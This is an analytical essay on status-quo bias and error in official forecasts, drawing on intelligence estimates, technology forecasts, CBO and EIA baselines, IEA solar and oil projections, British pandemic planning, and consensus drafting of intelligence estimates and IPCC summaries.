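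Tetlock and Mellers (2014) made a related objection in *Judging political judgment*. They noted that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. More than half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect. Tetlock and Mellers compared this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, rather than in St. Louis. They also distrusted ratings of difficulty made afterwards. If China and Japan get through a year without a fatal clash at sea, a rater may call the question easy, even though a single junior officer could have caused one.

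Mandel and Barnes then studied a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. They translated the words these forecasts used, such as "likely", into numbers. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they again found good calibration and underconfidence. They also found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result, partly because the most authoritative judgments in the reports did as well as the others. This is some evidence against the objection, though an important judgment is not necessarily a difficult one.

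The Canadian officials were more accurate and more cautious than the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, but the length of the forecasts and the knowledge that someone would check them probably explain more of the difference than government employment does. Tetlock's study covered 284 experts and about 28,000 predictions. Experts who were 80% or 90% sure were often right only 60% or 70% of the time, according to The Washington Times, and they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from past data. However, they answered anonymously, and many of their weakest forecasts looked five years or more ahead. In a tournament that Tetlock and Mellers ran with horizons similar to the Canadian ones, the best teams of outside forecasters achieved Brier scores similar to the officials'.

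### Technologies that arrived late or not at all

Technology forecasters have often expected too much. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

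Kahn and Wiener gave no numbers, but if "very likely" means 80%, about 80 of their 100 innovations should have appeared. If 40 did, which is close to what the panel found, forecasting 80% for every item gives a Brier score of 0.40, the same as forecasting that none would appear. Accuracy varied widely by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, so "very likely" was about right, but in the other eight fields the share was half or less.

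Official technology forecasts can be too optimistic in the same way. In the late 1980s the US Army asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to identify the technologies that would matter most for ground warfare. The resulting study, STAR21, was published in 1992 and contained detailed forecasts for about the next 15 years and broader ones for the next 30. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked senior Army scientists to grade those forecasts.

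For each of 104 topics, the scientists judged whether the forecast was about right, too high, too low or simply wrong, or whether the study had missed something entirely. Their answers fell about evenly into four of the five categories. They chose "too low" for only a few topics, including computer memory and the use of many linked computers on one task. Overall, they gave the study about a C.

STAR21 looked too optimistic on the technologies it covered, but the scientists evaluating it could also name what it had left out. The most important omission was the World Wide Web. The study also missed the extraordinary growth in the number of personal computers connected to the internet. Its forecast of an "information explosion" was both too optimistic and incomplete. According to the graders, the forecasters underestimated the problem of having too much information and overestimated the likely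 solutions, and that part of the study did not mention search engines.

Lyons and colleagues did not much blame the forecasters for missing the Web, since few technologists in 1992 could have predicted its impact. If that is right, the omission was reasonable and not a sign of status-quo bias. The underestimates in computing are harder to excuse, because hardware had been improving quickly for decades.

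The evaluation has weaknesses. All the graders worked for the Army, although the low grade suggests they were not especially lenient. Most received only the relevant part of a summary volume, and some of what they listed as missing was elsewhere in the study. They also graded the 30-year forecasts after only 16 years.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, reached a more favourable result. Expert assessors gave forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, on subjects from guns and missiles to unmanned systems, an average accuracy of 0.76. This figure averages how accurate each statement was, so it is not the share that came true. Every statement could have been about three-quarters right, or three-quarters of them could have been entirely right and the rest almost entirely wrong. The panel that rated Kahn and Wiener's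 list used a stricter standard, asking whether a forecast was both good and on time. The two results therefore do not show that forecasters improved between 1967 and the 1990s, or that weapons are easier to predict than consumer technology.

Kott and Perconti also found that accuracy differed strongly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain this from their data. An obvious possible explanation is Moore's Law, which gave forecasters a steady trend to extend, though it helps more with predicting how computers will perform than how people will use them. That would fit STAR21, which missed the Web despite devoting a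 whole section to computer science.

Fye and colleagues looked at nine characteristics of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods such as trend fitting were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen. When forecasters got the date wrong, they were as likely to be too late as too early.

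### How the choice of evidence produces opposite errors

The choice of which forecasts or events to examine limits the errors an evaluation can find. Every item on Kahn and Wiener's list was an innovation, so any item that failed was a prediction of too much change. A review of the list could not show whether the two men had been too cautious about other technologies. Critics of Global Trends who start with 9/11 or the financial crisis have the reverse problem, because they can find changes the reports failed to predict but not predicted changes that never happened.

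A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Of 300 conceivable innovations, a forecaster lists 100 as likely. Of these, 45 appear, along with 60 of the 200 left out. An evaluator who checks the list finds 55 errors, all of them too optimistic. Another evaluator, who starts from the 105 innovations that appeared, finds 60 errors, all omissions. Each could argue convincingly that the forecaster was biased, although the forecaster expected 100 innovations and 105 appeared, so there was almost no bias in the total amount of change.

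The published evaluations differ in just this respect:

| Evaluation | Horizon | Errors it could find | Errors it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of Global Trends | 13 to 20 years | Both kinds, but omissions are easier to notice | Both kinds |
| Smith on Soviet estimates | Up to about 8 years | Both kinds | The most serious were all too little change |
| Mandel and Barnes | Mostly under a year | Errors in stated forecasts, but not omissions | Probabilities too close to 50% |
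| Albright | 33 years | Too much change only | Too much change |
| Lyons and colleagues | 15 to 30 years | Both kinds | More overestimates than underestimates, but large omissions |
| Fye and colleagues | Various | Dates too early or too late | Equally common |

The evaluations that allowed for both kinds of error usually found both. Lyons and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison for technology, and their result suggests that the same forecasters can be too optimistic about the technologies they know and overlook the one that matters most. A count of topics gives the Web the same weight as any other topic, although it may have changed life more than all the overestimated topics combined would have if they had arrived on time.

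Lenient scoring can hide both overestimates and underestimates of change. If an evaluator accepts an innovation that arrived ten years late, a list of predictions will look less exaggerated. If the evaluator counts a single statement that something "could" happen as a forecast, a cautious official report will appear to have missed less upheaval. Strict scoring makes both errors look larger, which sharpens the apparent contrast between daring futurists and timid officials.

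Organisations that grade their own forecasts tend to be lenient. In ECFR's *2025*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave its predictions for 2024 a score of 7 out of 10, even though one of the most important, that Joe Biden would remain president, was wrong. It joked that its scoring system had no negative marks and promised to concentrate on questions with a clear yes or no answer. Ipsos' *Fractured Power* reviews scenarios that the research company wrote in 2021. Ipsos had thought a scenario called "Familiar Power" the most likely, but decided that events had turned out more like another, in which states became fragile and the world fragmented. Ipsos presents this as evidence for the value of scenario planning, which may be fair, but the scenario it thought most likely was too close to the status quo.

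Vague claims leave evaluators even more room for interpretation. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had analysts read passages from American intelligence reports and estimate what probability the author of each had in mind. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these estimates correlated strongly with the analysts' own forecasts. So the analysts may have been scoring their own opinions as well as the reports. The problem would be worse with a report from 1997, because today's readers know what happened next.

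Mandel and Barnes instead excluded vague claims, then checked whether this had distorted their result. About 16% of the forecasts used words such as "could" rather than a number. Counting each of these as 50% worsened the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good. But a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the check cannot show whether the analysts were vaguest about upheavals.

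Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others before they could be scored. British and European foresight reports may be an extreme case, since apparently no one has published scores for them comparable to the American and Canadian work. In the mid-2010s, British military intelligence still had no system for checking how often its analysts' predictions came true. The latest edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, the closest British equivalent to Global Trends, explores the future through five fictitious "worlds", according to Minnich (2025). An evaluator could judge which of the five came closest, but without probabilities could not say how much the outcome should have surprised the authors.

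### Do institutions explain the contrast?

Comparisons usually set official forecasts about politics against independent forecasts about technology, so any difference between the two could come from the subject rather than the forecaster. Governments and borders often stay the same for decades and then change suddenly, so forecasts about them will mostly be wrong by missing a change. An innovation that engineers are already working on may arrive late or prove too expensive, so forecasts about it will more often be wrong by expecting it too soon.

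The remaining combinations, official forecasts about technology and independent ones about politics, do not fit the contrast well. STAR21 was an official study, yet it overestimated far more technologies than it underestimated. Its task was to find technologies that the Army should support, which would encourage optimism. The European Council on Foreign Relations and Ipsos are independent of the intelligence agencies, but both expected more continuity than there was. NightWatch acknowledges that most bankers and investors also failed to anticipate the 2008 crisis.

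In Fye and colleagues' sample of technology forecasts, those from governments needed more interpretation but had success rates similar to those from other sources. This is evidence against the idea that governments are simply worse at forecasting technology, although their errors could still run in a different direction.

Deep expertise may tie forecasters to the status quo more than working for a government does. Treverton recalls a meeting of specialists on Germany, many of them scholars rather than officials, in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall came down. He argued that German unification was inevitable, though he did not claim it was near, and his colleagues thought he was being mischievous at best. He believes that people who know a subject thoroughly have trouble imagining that it could be otherwise, and that some of the West Germans also did not want unification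 because of its cost. According to a seminar transcript from Edge (2015), John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, observed that the agency's analysts who were quickest to see East Germany disintegrating were new to the subject, and the veterans were the slowest. Both accounts are recollections after the event, and nobody seems to have counted how often newcomers raised false alarms about other countries.

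Official bodies do face different accountability from most futurists. A futurist who predicts a dramatic change that never comes may lose little, but an intelligence agency can face a public inquiry. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that constant warnings against overconfidence mainly teach analysts to hedge. Hedging could explain the Canadian underconfidence, but it moves probabilities towards 50%, which would raise the probability given to a rare upheaval.

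Accountability can also push the same agency in different directions at different times. Tetlock and Mellers describe how agencies blamed for a mistake try above all not to repeat it, so they become readier to sound the alarm after missing a threat and more reluctant after a false alarm. American intelligence failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 it wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. These two cases prove little, and the Iraq estimate had other causes, but an evaluator who looked only at 2001 would have reported the opposite bias from one who looked only at 2002.

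## Baselines that hold policy and old assumptions fixed

Official forecasters, unlike most independent ones, are often required by law or mandate to assume that governments will leave existing policies alone. Forecasts made this way are called current-policy baselines. Governments do change their policies, so some errors are predictable. But the agencies have also made large errors that have little to do with policy, and these are harder to defend.

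### What the analysts have to assume

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 sets most of the rules for CBO's ten-year baseline. The baseline assumes that a tax cut with an end date in law ends on that date, and that spending Congress approves year by year grows with inflation from its latest level. Some of the rules depart from the law as written. For instance, CBO must assume that Social Security, the public pension, will keep paying full benefits after its trust fund runs out, although the programme would then have no legal authority to pay them.

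The analysts estimate growth, inflation, interest rates and the number of people who will claim each benefit, then calculate revenue and spending under the fixed rules. In the long-term projections, more debt also raises interest rates and reduces private investment, so the analysts have to make the budget and economic figures consistent.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, follows a similar procedure in its Annual Energy Outlook. For the main projection, called the reference case, analysts feed outside projections of oil prices and GDP growth into a large model of American energy supply and demand, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). They assume that current laws and regulations stay in place and that policies with an end date expire on schedule.

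Suppose that builders put up 10 wind farms a year with a tax credit and 5 without it, and that the credit has two years left. A ten-year baseline that assumes the credit will expire on schedule then projects 2 × 10 + 8 × 5 = 60 new wind farms. If Congress keeps renewing the credit, builders put up 100. Two years later, the analysts start from a renewed credit, assume again that it will expire, and make the same error. EIA acknowledges that it underestimated renewable energy in this way because Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times.

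The IEA has no such law to follow, and its scenarios differ in how much future policy they include. Its Current Policies Scenario includes only existing law, while its Stated Policies Scenario adds firm plans but not every announced target. Before including a target, analysts judge whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow the government to meet it.

In the 2025 edition, this difference changed the projected direction of oil demand. Evans reported that year that demand peaks around 2030 under stated policies, but under current policies it is 11% above its present level in 2050. The current-policies result depends on assuming that South Korea and Japan do not carry out their latest electricity plans, that EU countries miss their coal phase-out dates, and that electric cars never gain a larger share of sales in India or the United States.

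The IEA warned against calling the Current Policies Scenario "business as usual". It argued that where new technologies are already spreading, business as usual would mean they keep spreading, in some cases faster. The scenario therefore requires pessimistic assumptions about technology as well as a freeze on policy. The IEA dropped the scenario in 2020 and restored it in 2025 under American pressure.

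### Why legislators want a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline is most useful when legislators have a reason to dispute it. In 2025 Congress had to decide whether to extend the 2017 tax cuts, most of which were about to expire. CBO estimated that the bill to extend them, which included many other measures, would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. Senate Republicans preferred to compare it with current policy, which treated the expiring cuts as permanent. Against that baseline, the bill slightly reduced deficits.

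If CBO had to predict what Congress would do, it might well have predicted the extension, which would then have appeared to cost nothing. The agency would also have to predict elections, which it could hardly do without seeming to take sides. EIA has a similar reason for caution. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) states that, by law, no other official approves the agency's forecasts. That independence is easier to protect if EIA applies the same rule to every policy.

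This is a good argument for measuring bills against a fixed baseline, but not for using the same figures to plan a power grid or decide how much debt a country can carry. Those decisions require knowing what will probably happen, including what legislators will probably do.

### How the condition gets lost

In January 2001 CBO projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011, assuming that laws would not change. That month Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the expected surpluses left room for tax cuts. Legislators used the projection as a reason to pass a large tax cut a few months later, even though doing so broke the projection's assumption. The government ran deficits totaling about $6.1 trillion over those ten years, and CBO later attributed most of the difference to new laws.

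Readers can overlook the conditions attached to energy projections in less dramatic ways. EIA describes its projections as what could happen given certain assumptions, but most readers will take a line labelled "reference case" as the expected path. The alternative cases can make this worse because they look like a range of uncertainty. They vary economic growth, oil prices, oil and gas supply and the cost of zero-carbon technology, but all of them keep current laws in place, so a reader who treats the highest and lowest lines as limits rules out new policy without noticing.

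Readers of the IEA also treat its scenarios as forecasts. IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a summary by an international refrigeration institute, describes the main scenarios as "business-as-usual" and reports that the IEA "predicts" a 40% rise in peak electricity demand. The National Center for Energy Analytics (2026), a think tank critical of the IEA, calls the scenarios forecasts throughout its introduction and complains that the 2024 edition had none in which the world stayed on its actual path. The IEA would reply that the spread of electric cars and solar panels is part of that path. Each side picks different present trends and describes its preferred scenario as their continuation.

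### EIA's record

EIA is unusually open about its errors. EIA's *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021* gives the average size of the error for each quantity and the share of projections that were too high. These are some of the results:

| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96% |
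| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Electricity from coal | 48.8% | 98% |
| Electricity from natural gas | 19.8% | 8% |
| Electricity from solar | 46.2% | 20% |
| Electricity from wind | 29.4% | 16% |
| Electricity from nuclear power | 3.9% | 63% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Price of natural gas for power stations | 46.9% | 58% |

The errors in EIA's electricity projections fit status-quo bias well. Coal power declined faster than projected, while gas, wind and solar power grew faster. Errors were small for nuclear power, which changed little over the period. By contrast, projections of the gas price missed by almost half on average, but 58% were too high and about 42% too low, so the problem was much more uncertainty than bias.

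EIA's projections of total energy consumption erred in the other direction. Its analysts assumed that demand would keep growing at a roughly constant pace, but from the mid-2000s Americans used about the same amount of energy each year. A no-change forecast would have been better than the official one.

These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the projections are not independent. An unexpected shale gas boom in 2010, for example, makes the 2005, 2006 and 2007 editions all wrong at once. The figures for electricity by source also cover only the editions since 2007, a period when coal happened to collapse.

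EIA attributes its error in projecting energy used per dollar of GDP to the rule about policy. The reference case leaves out laws that nobody has passed yet, and new laws have usually made the economy more energy-efficient. The agency has known about this error for a long time. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*, 93% of the projections of energy per dollar were already too high. Users who know about the error can adjust for it, so it does less harm than an error nobody has measured.

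Policy explains the errors in oil and gas production forecasts much less well. EIA attributes them mainly to better drilling, such as longer horizontal wells, which made production cheaper than its model assumed. To cover such surprises, the agency publishes a case that assumes more plentiful resources and faster technical progress than the reference case, but in some years actual gas production exceeded even that case. Congress lifted restrictions on crude oil exports in late 2015, which helped oil production, but the boom had begun years earlier.

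The best way to separate errors caused by new laws from errors caused by analysts' assumptions would be to rerun an old edition of the model with the laws that Congress later passed, changing nothing else. Any remaining error would come from the assumptions about technology, prices and the economy. Without this test, an agency can blame policy for more of its errors than it should.

### The IEA and solar power

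The IEA's solar projections are the best-known case of an official agency underestimating change. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023 (The Economist, 2024, *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world*). Greenpeace, which many experts considered unrealistic, had projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, which was also too low.

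The IEA projected that solar capacity would grow from 23 to 244 gigawatts in 21 years. That is an average of 10.5 gigawatts a year, compared with the 7 or 8 that the world installed in 2009, so the agency had held yearly additions nearly constant. Each later edition took account of the latest jump in installations but showed them levelling off from there, and then installations jumped again.

Extending the growth rate would also have been wrong. Solar capacity grew by almost half in 2009, and fourteen more years at 45% would have brought it to more than 4,000 gigawatts by 2023, about three times the actual figure. If the IEA's additions are spread evenly, its projection for 2023 comes to about 170 gigawatts, an eighth of the actual figure. Capacity actually grew 34% a year, slower than in 2009 but much faster than the 12% or so that the IEA's figures implied.

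The IEA's defence, that governments later adopted stronger policies, is partly true. China, for example, introduced a national subsidy for solar power in 2011. But the agency's 2010 edition introduced a scenario that counted announced plans as well as existing laws, and its solar forecast was also far too low. According to a 2015 analysis by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell, the scenario projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, a level the world reached by early 2015.

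The cost of solar power has fallen by 90% since 2010. Cheaper panels sell better without subsidies and make ambitious policies cheaper for governments to adopt. So some of what the IEA counts as policy change resulted from falling costs, which it could have projected better.

The agency may still be underestimating solar growth. In its 2025 Stated Policies Scenario, solar output roughly quadruples between 2024 and 2035, which requires growth of 13 to 15% a year, compared with almost 30% in 2024. Growth has to slow at some point, because grids can absorb only so much midday power without more storage, but the expectation of a slowdown was wrong for fifteen years.

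### Forecasts that extended growth too far

In the 1970s, energy forecasters made the opposite error. American energy use had grown by about 3.5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1972 the Department of the Interior projected that it would keep growing at about this rate, from 69 quadrillion British thermal units (a unit of energy) in 1971 to about 190 quadrillion in 2000. Actual use in 2000 was about 99 quadrillion. A forecast of no growth would have had an error about a third as large.

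Nuclear power was a more extreme case. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, expected the country to have around 1,000 reactors by the end of the century, but it had just over 100 by then.

In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters had been much too sure of them. They had not foreseen how far businesses and households would cut their energy use after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

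These forecasters expected energy use to change far more than it did. But they also assumed that the relationship between economic growth and energy use would stay as it had been for twenty years, and it changed. Whether this counts as status-quo bias depends on whether an evaluator measures the level of energy use or its relationship to growth. The IEA made a similar mistake about solar power but underestimated change, because it expected a trend to end and the trend continued.

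### Using past errors to set a range

An agency that cannot avoid such errors can at least tell users how large they tend to be. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested ways of doing this with the Annual Energy Outlook. The basic method is to collect the errors in past projections made a given number of years ahead, such as five, and use their spread to draw a range around the new projection.

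Kaack and colleagues compared methods using a score that extends the Brier score to whole probability distributions, and tested each method on outcomes not used to build it. A simple bell curve fitted to past errors did comparatively well across many quantities, and did better than the range formed by EIA's own alternative cases. Kaack and colleagues then published ranges for 18 of the main quantities in the 2016 edition.

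This is strong evidence that an agency's alternative cases are a poor guide to uncertainty. Analysts vary assumptions only as far as seems reasonable, and they tend to vary just one or two at a time. Past errors reflect everything that went wrong, including new laws and events no one had thought of.

However, a wider range does not correct a projection that is consistently too high. EIA overestimated energy per dollar of GDP in 96% of its projections. If it drew a symmetrical range around the next one, the outcome would probably fall in the lower half. EIA would also have to lower the centre of the range. It would then be forecasting policy, even if it only assumed that Congress will keep passing efficiency laws at the usual rate.

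The method is also weakest at the long horizons that matter most for official foresight. EIA's comparison starts with the 1994 edition and ends with outcomes in 2021, so at most eight editions could have been checked twenty years ahead. The same financial crisis and shale boom affected all of them. A range based on so few separate surprises could easily be too narrow or too wide.

### Assumption drag

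Many of these errors lasted through edition after edition, even though the analysts had new data each year. The political scientist William Ascher called this "assumption drag" in *Forecasting* (1978), a review of several decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. The term describes forecasters' continued use of core assumptions after new evidence has made them outdated. Population forecasters, for example, still assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s when the baby boom had already begun.

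Ascher gave several reasons why forecasters rely on old assumptions. They borrow assumptions from fields they don't know well, and specialists in those fields may have already abandoned them. An energy model that uses an outside GDP projection, for instance, also adopts that projection's assumptions about how AI will affect growth. Data arrive late, and a large model takes so long to build that its inputs can be out of date before it produces a result. Forecasters also can't easily tell whether a few unusual years are the start of a new trend or just noise.

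The last reason is a fair excuse for some delay. A forecaster who changed the assumed birth rate after every unusual year would often be wrong, and Armstrong and colleagues' warning against short trends also applies. The delay becomes a bias when errors keep the same sign for much longer than chance would allow. EIA's projections of total energy consumption come close to this. Consumption levelled off in the mid-2000s, but EIA kept projecting growth in edition after edition. The agency says it had assumed steady economic trends, while the economy grew more slowly after 2008 and shifted towards activities that use less energy.

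Ascher found that the accuracy of forecasts depended much more on their core assumptions than on the sophistication of their methods. A model works out what follows from its assumptions, so if they are wrong, a more sophisticated model will still give the wrong answer. For example, if GDP grows by 3% a year and energy use per dollar of GDP falls by 1% a year, energy use rises by 48% in twenty years. If energy use per dollar falls by 2.5% a year instead, energy use rises by only 9%. An analyst could replace this calculation with a model of every boiler and lorry in the country, but if the model assumed that the efficiency of each one improved by 1% a year, the answer would still be about 48%.

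A complex model can even make forecasters keep old assumptions for longer, because changing one assumption may mean weeks of work on the others. Outsiders also find it harder to see which assumption produced the result. Ascher found that the most useful thing to know about a forecast was how recently it was made, which favours simple methods that analysts can repeat often.

### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

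Assumption drag also affected British pandemic planning. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government's only pandemic strategy was for influenza and dated from 2011. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The strategy allowed for disruption to normal life. The public version of the government's 2017 risk register allowed for an influenza pandemic that infected half the population and killed up to 750,000 people, about three times as many as later died with Covid-19 in Britain. For a new infectious disease other than influenza, it allowed for several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

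The planners' core assumption was that a new influenza virus would spread too fast for anyone to stop, so they planned to treat the sick and cope with the deaths. They prepared little for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, and did not plan for a lockdown. These measures work better against a disease with a longer incubation period, because officials have more time to find people before they infect others.

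Evidence against this assumption had been available for years. Health authorities contained SARS, another coronavirus, in 2003 by isolating patients and their contacts. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a third coronavirus, South Korea built up its capacity to test and trace. In 2016 British health officials held an exercise about a MERS outbreak and discussed quarantine, but the national strategy stayed the same. Work to improve pandemic planning later stalled, partly because the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

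In defence of the planners, influenza had caused every major respiratory pandemic of the previous century, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. If the next one had also been influenza, the strategy would have looked much better. The inquiry accepted that giving influenza priority was understandable, but criticised planners for effectively excluding everything else. The limit of 100 deaths supports this criticism, because a planner could think a coronavirus pandemic unlikely and still recognise that one would kill more than 100 people.

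### The World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA published its latest outlook on 19 November 2026, almost nine months into a war with Iran that had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf. By then the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply, or more than 10 million barrels a day on average. *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (Blum, 2026) reports that Gulf exports had recovered to nearly 90% of their pre-war level, but that fighting had escalated again that week.

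The main scenarios barely changed from the year before, largely because of the rule about policy. The crisis could affect long-term demand mainly through government decisions, and most governments had not yet responded with laws or firm plans by the August cut-off.

The IEA's stated-policies projections changed dramatically in the 2022 edition, after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. Evans recounts that the agency then expected demand for each fossil fuel to peak, whereas a year earlier it had expected a plateau. Before the 2022 outlook appeared, the United States had passed a large package of clean energy subsidies and the European Union had set out a plan to replace Russian gas. The projections depend on how quickly governments legislate after a shock, which may be a poor guide to how much the shock will eventually change. A fast revision can also go too far. In 2022 the IEA expected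 gas demand to peak by the end of the decade, but by 2025 it expected growth until 2035.

In response to the Hormuz crisis, the IEA added a fourth projection, the Additional Response Case. It assumes that worries about energy security lead to faster electrification, more efficiency and less dependence on imported fuel. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that world oil demand in this case is 97 million barrels a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million under stated policies. Demand in the new case falls to 85 million by 2050.

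Total demand is cut by only about 4%, but it may be a poor measure of the effects of what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that, if the risks to shipping last, the oil that needs to pass through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million in 2035. Buyers would still use almost as much oil, but they would get it from elsewhere or by other routes.

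The new case is an improvement on leaving the response out, but the IEA gives no probability for it. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, repeated that none of the scenarios are forecasts. He also said he saw no "credible pathway" back to the way the energy world was before, which is a confident forecast. The title of the agency's press release, *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), goes on to say that the duration of the shock will determine the scale of the change. A planner would therefore want to know how long the IEA expects the disruption to last and how likely the stronger response is.

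The agency does make ordinary forecasts in its monthly oil report, but it has struggled to predict the effects of the crisis there too. In June, after the United States announced an interim agreement to end the war, the IEA expected a large oil surplus in 2027 once supply through the strait had recovered, according to CNA's *IEA sees significant 2027 oil surplus after Hormuz recovery* (2026). That could still happen, but in November supplies were tight, there was no lasting agreement and oil cost more than $90 a barrel.

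The IEA had recognised the danger in earlier editions. In 2024 it wrote that conflict in the Middle East made the potential for disruption high, and that about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through Hormuz. But that edition's Stated Policies Scenario projected looser markets, with spare crude oil capacity rising to 8 million barrels a day by 2030 and new projects adding almost 50% to the world's capacity to export liquefied gas. The spare oil capacity made the scenario look safe, but most of the world's spare capacity is in Saudi Arabia and its neighbours. Much of their oil leaves through the strait, so that capacity would have been hard to use in the crisis the IEA had warned about.

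## Drafting by consensus

An agency with up-to-date assumptions can still publish a forecast that understates change if it drafts by consensus, meaning that several parties must all accept the wording before the report comes out. The American intelligence agencies write National Intelligence Estimates, their most authoritative joint judgements, in roughly this way. Governments use a stricter version to approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

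### How American agencies agree on an estimate

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that produced the estimates from 1952 to 1967. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he compared the procedure to an assembly line with eight or more stations. The National Intelligence Council runs the process today, but the main steps are similar.

The agencies begin by agreeing on the questions. A possibility that nobody asks about will probably not appear in the text. Specialists in each agency then pass on the raw reports they find credible. The senior estimators see only those reports, and Kent admitted that specialists could discard a correct report because they did not believe it. Reports that match what specialists already expect are more likely to be passed on.

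A small staff combines the agencies' written contributions into one draft, which agency representatives then go through in a series of meetings. Established facts usually stay unchanged, such as Kent's example that the Soviet Union had a heavy jet bomber called the Bison. Nobody in Washington knew exactly how many Bisons there were, but agencies that disagreed could at least compare figures. Predictions about what a foreign leader will decide are much harder to defend, because the leader may not have decided yet and no document can settle the argument. The quickest way to end such an argument is to choose a weaker word, such as "may" instead of "will probably".

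The heads of the agencies approve the final text, and an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote. Kent wanted an estimate to contain either the best agreed judgement or a clearly identified disagreement, and a dissenting note can preserve a view that bargaining would have removed. But only agencies can add these notes, so an analyst who disagrees with her own superiors can't. Small differences also rarely seem worth a formal dissent. A disagreement over whether a probability is 10% or 25% can easily go unrecorded, even though it may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take precautions.

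A government can also leave out a dissent after the agencies have finished an estimate. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the version the government published that month omitted its dissent. The majority had overestimated a threat, so coordination does not always push a text towards the status quo.

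### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC separates the science from the negotiation more clearly. Governments agree on the outline of a report, and scientists write the chapters. Experts review the first draft, and governments join them for the second. A finding usually survives drafting and review if research published before a cut-off date supports it and the chapter's authors can agree on how confident they are. Very new results miss the cut-off. If the authors disagree, they may give a wide range, attach low confidence to the finding or write that there is no consensus.

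The authors then condense thousands of pages into a summary for policymakers that is a few dozen pages long, leaving out most findings for lack of space. Governments comment in writing, and then their delegates meet the authors for about a week to go through the summary sentence by sentence. The chair shows each sentence on a screen and asks for objections. If a delegation objects, the authors suggest other wording or a smaller group negotiates it. The sentence goes in once nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

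Governments can therefore remove or weaken a true statement much more easily than insert a false one. In 1995 a draft summary described human influence on the climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after long negotiations the delegates settled on "discernible". In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The deleted findings stayed in the chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing each line, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

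### Five agencies and one sentence

Suppose five agencies have to judge whether an allied government will collapse within ten years. They put the probability at 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60%, which gives a mean of 24% and a median of 15%. The agency at 60% would like to write "likely", but it is outnumbered four to one and gives way, and all five accept "unlikely".

A precaution that would cost 1 and avert a loss of 5 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 20%. It is therefore worth taking based on the mean but not the median.

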